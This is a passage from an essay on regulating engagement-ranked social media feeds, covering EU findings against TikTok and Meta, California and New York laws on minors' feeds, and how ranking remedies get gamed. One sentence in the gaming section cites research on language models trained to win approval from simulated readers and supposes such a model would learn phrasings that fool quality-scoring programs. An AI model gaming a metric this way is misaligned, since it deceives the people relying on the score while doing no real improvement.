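The European Commission has so far applied these articles to feeds mainly to address compulsive use and mental health. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok's endless scrolling, autoplay and personalised recommendations broke the law because they could put people into "autopilot mode". TikTok called this "categorically false and entirely meritless", according to Stokel-Walker's *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026). In July the Commission made a similar preliminary finding against Facebook and Instagram, according to Law360's *EU Finds Meta's 'Addictive Design' Breaches Digital Rules*.

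On 6 November the European Commission turned to what TikTok recommends. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes "rabbit holes", in which someone who watches a few videos about sadness or body image gets more and more of them. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, points out that the reasoning will affect other large platforms with similar feeds. The case is close to the subject of public attention because the complaint is about the sequence of videos, each of which may be harmless.

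A preliminary finding is an accusation, which the company can answer after reading the Commission's file. The Commission also consults a board of national regulators before it decides. If it confirms its view, it can fine the company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), which concerns scam advertisements. ByteDance, TikTok's parent, reportedly hoped for sales of up to $186 billion in 2025, so its maximum fine would be about $11 billion. The Commission's first fine under the Act, imposed on X in December 2025, was only €120 million. It was for misleading checkmarks, a poor archive of advertisements and obstructing researchers, none of which involved ranking.

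American states have concentrated on children. California's law, SB 976, bars platforms from giving minors feeds based on their past behaviour unless a parent consents, and limits a minor's default feed to an hour a day. Meta, TikTok and YouTube argued that choosing what to show is free speech. On 5 August 2026, Judge Edward Davila refused to block the law's main provisions (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). He accepted that removing content can express a view, but wrote that a personalised feed is "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests".

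The comparison to a mirror is too generous, because X's users liked the political posts it picked for them less than the ones it passed over. The weights in a ranking formula also reflect somebody's judgement about what matters. If other courts follow the ruling, a feed that only predicts engagement would get little protection, while one that deliberately favours accurate or bridging posts would look more like an editor's work. States could then restrict engagement ranking fairly easily but would struggle to require anything better.

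Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Mackey (2026) argues in *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights* that the law also violates the rights of teenagers, who use recommendations to find other people's speech. Later in August the court again refused to pause the law (Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*), and in October California asked a federal appeals court to uphold it (MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026)). The state had gone further in September, with a law against offering teenagers personalised accounts with addictive features (Law360's *Calif. Enacts Laws To Curb Addictive Feeds, AI Risks For Kids*).

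From 25 January 2027, New York's SAFE for Kids Act will require platforms to get a parent's consent before giving a minor an "addictive feed" or sending notifications about one between midnight and 6 a.m. According to Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules*, it covers platforms whose monthly users spend at least 20 per cent of their time on such feeds. Platforms can still show minors search results and feeds of accounts they follow. The law also affects adults, who will have to show that they are over 18 to keep a personalised feed, though platforms must offer a way to do so without government ID. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, sued on 23 November to stop the rules, arguing that they burden adults' speech and privacy (*NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules* (2026)). It is also challenging the state's plan for mental health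 warnings on social media, and a court has blocked a similar measure in Colorado (Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*).

These state laws may help children sleep, but they don't change the feeds of adults, who make up most of the audience that politicians, newsrooms and creators compete for.

### Every new target invites new tricks

Goodhart's law applies to the remedies too. Once a platform rewards compassion and curiosity, people will write "I'm genuinely curious how anyone can vote for these crooks". The programs that rate such qualities score only the wording. El and Zou trained language models to win approval from simulated readers, and a model trained in the same way to score well with these programs would presumably learn the phrases quickly.

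Bridging can be gamed with fake accounts. In the example with the hospital and the cat, suppose 20 members of group A open accounts posing as members of group B and use them to approve only the insult aimed at group B. The insult now has approval from 22 of the 120 accounts in group B, or 18 per cent, and from 40 per cent of group A. The lower of its two rates is now higher than the hospital's lower rate, so the insult goes to the top. Community Notes makes this harder by working out people's leanings from their past ratings, so an impostor has to spend weeks rating notes as a real opponent would.

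People already misuse controls, for example by reporting posts they merely disagree with. Platforms respond by capping how much such signals count and by giving less weight to users whose reports have proved unreliable. Surveys of random users are harder to manipulate because creators can't choose who is asked, but creators can still learn which sentimental stories people feel obliged to call worthwhile. Platforms can also get around laws. One near New York's threshold could keep its personalised feed at 19 per cent of users' time and put the rest of its effort into something just as hard to stop using.

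A new target can still be useful, since a measure that takes effort to fake is better than one that doesn't. But a platform has to notice when creators start faking it. It can do this by asking a separate random sample of users a second survey question that the ranking formula doesn't use. If predicted "worth your time" scores rise by a tenth over a year and the answers to the second question don't change, creators have probably learned to raise their scores without making better content.
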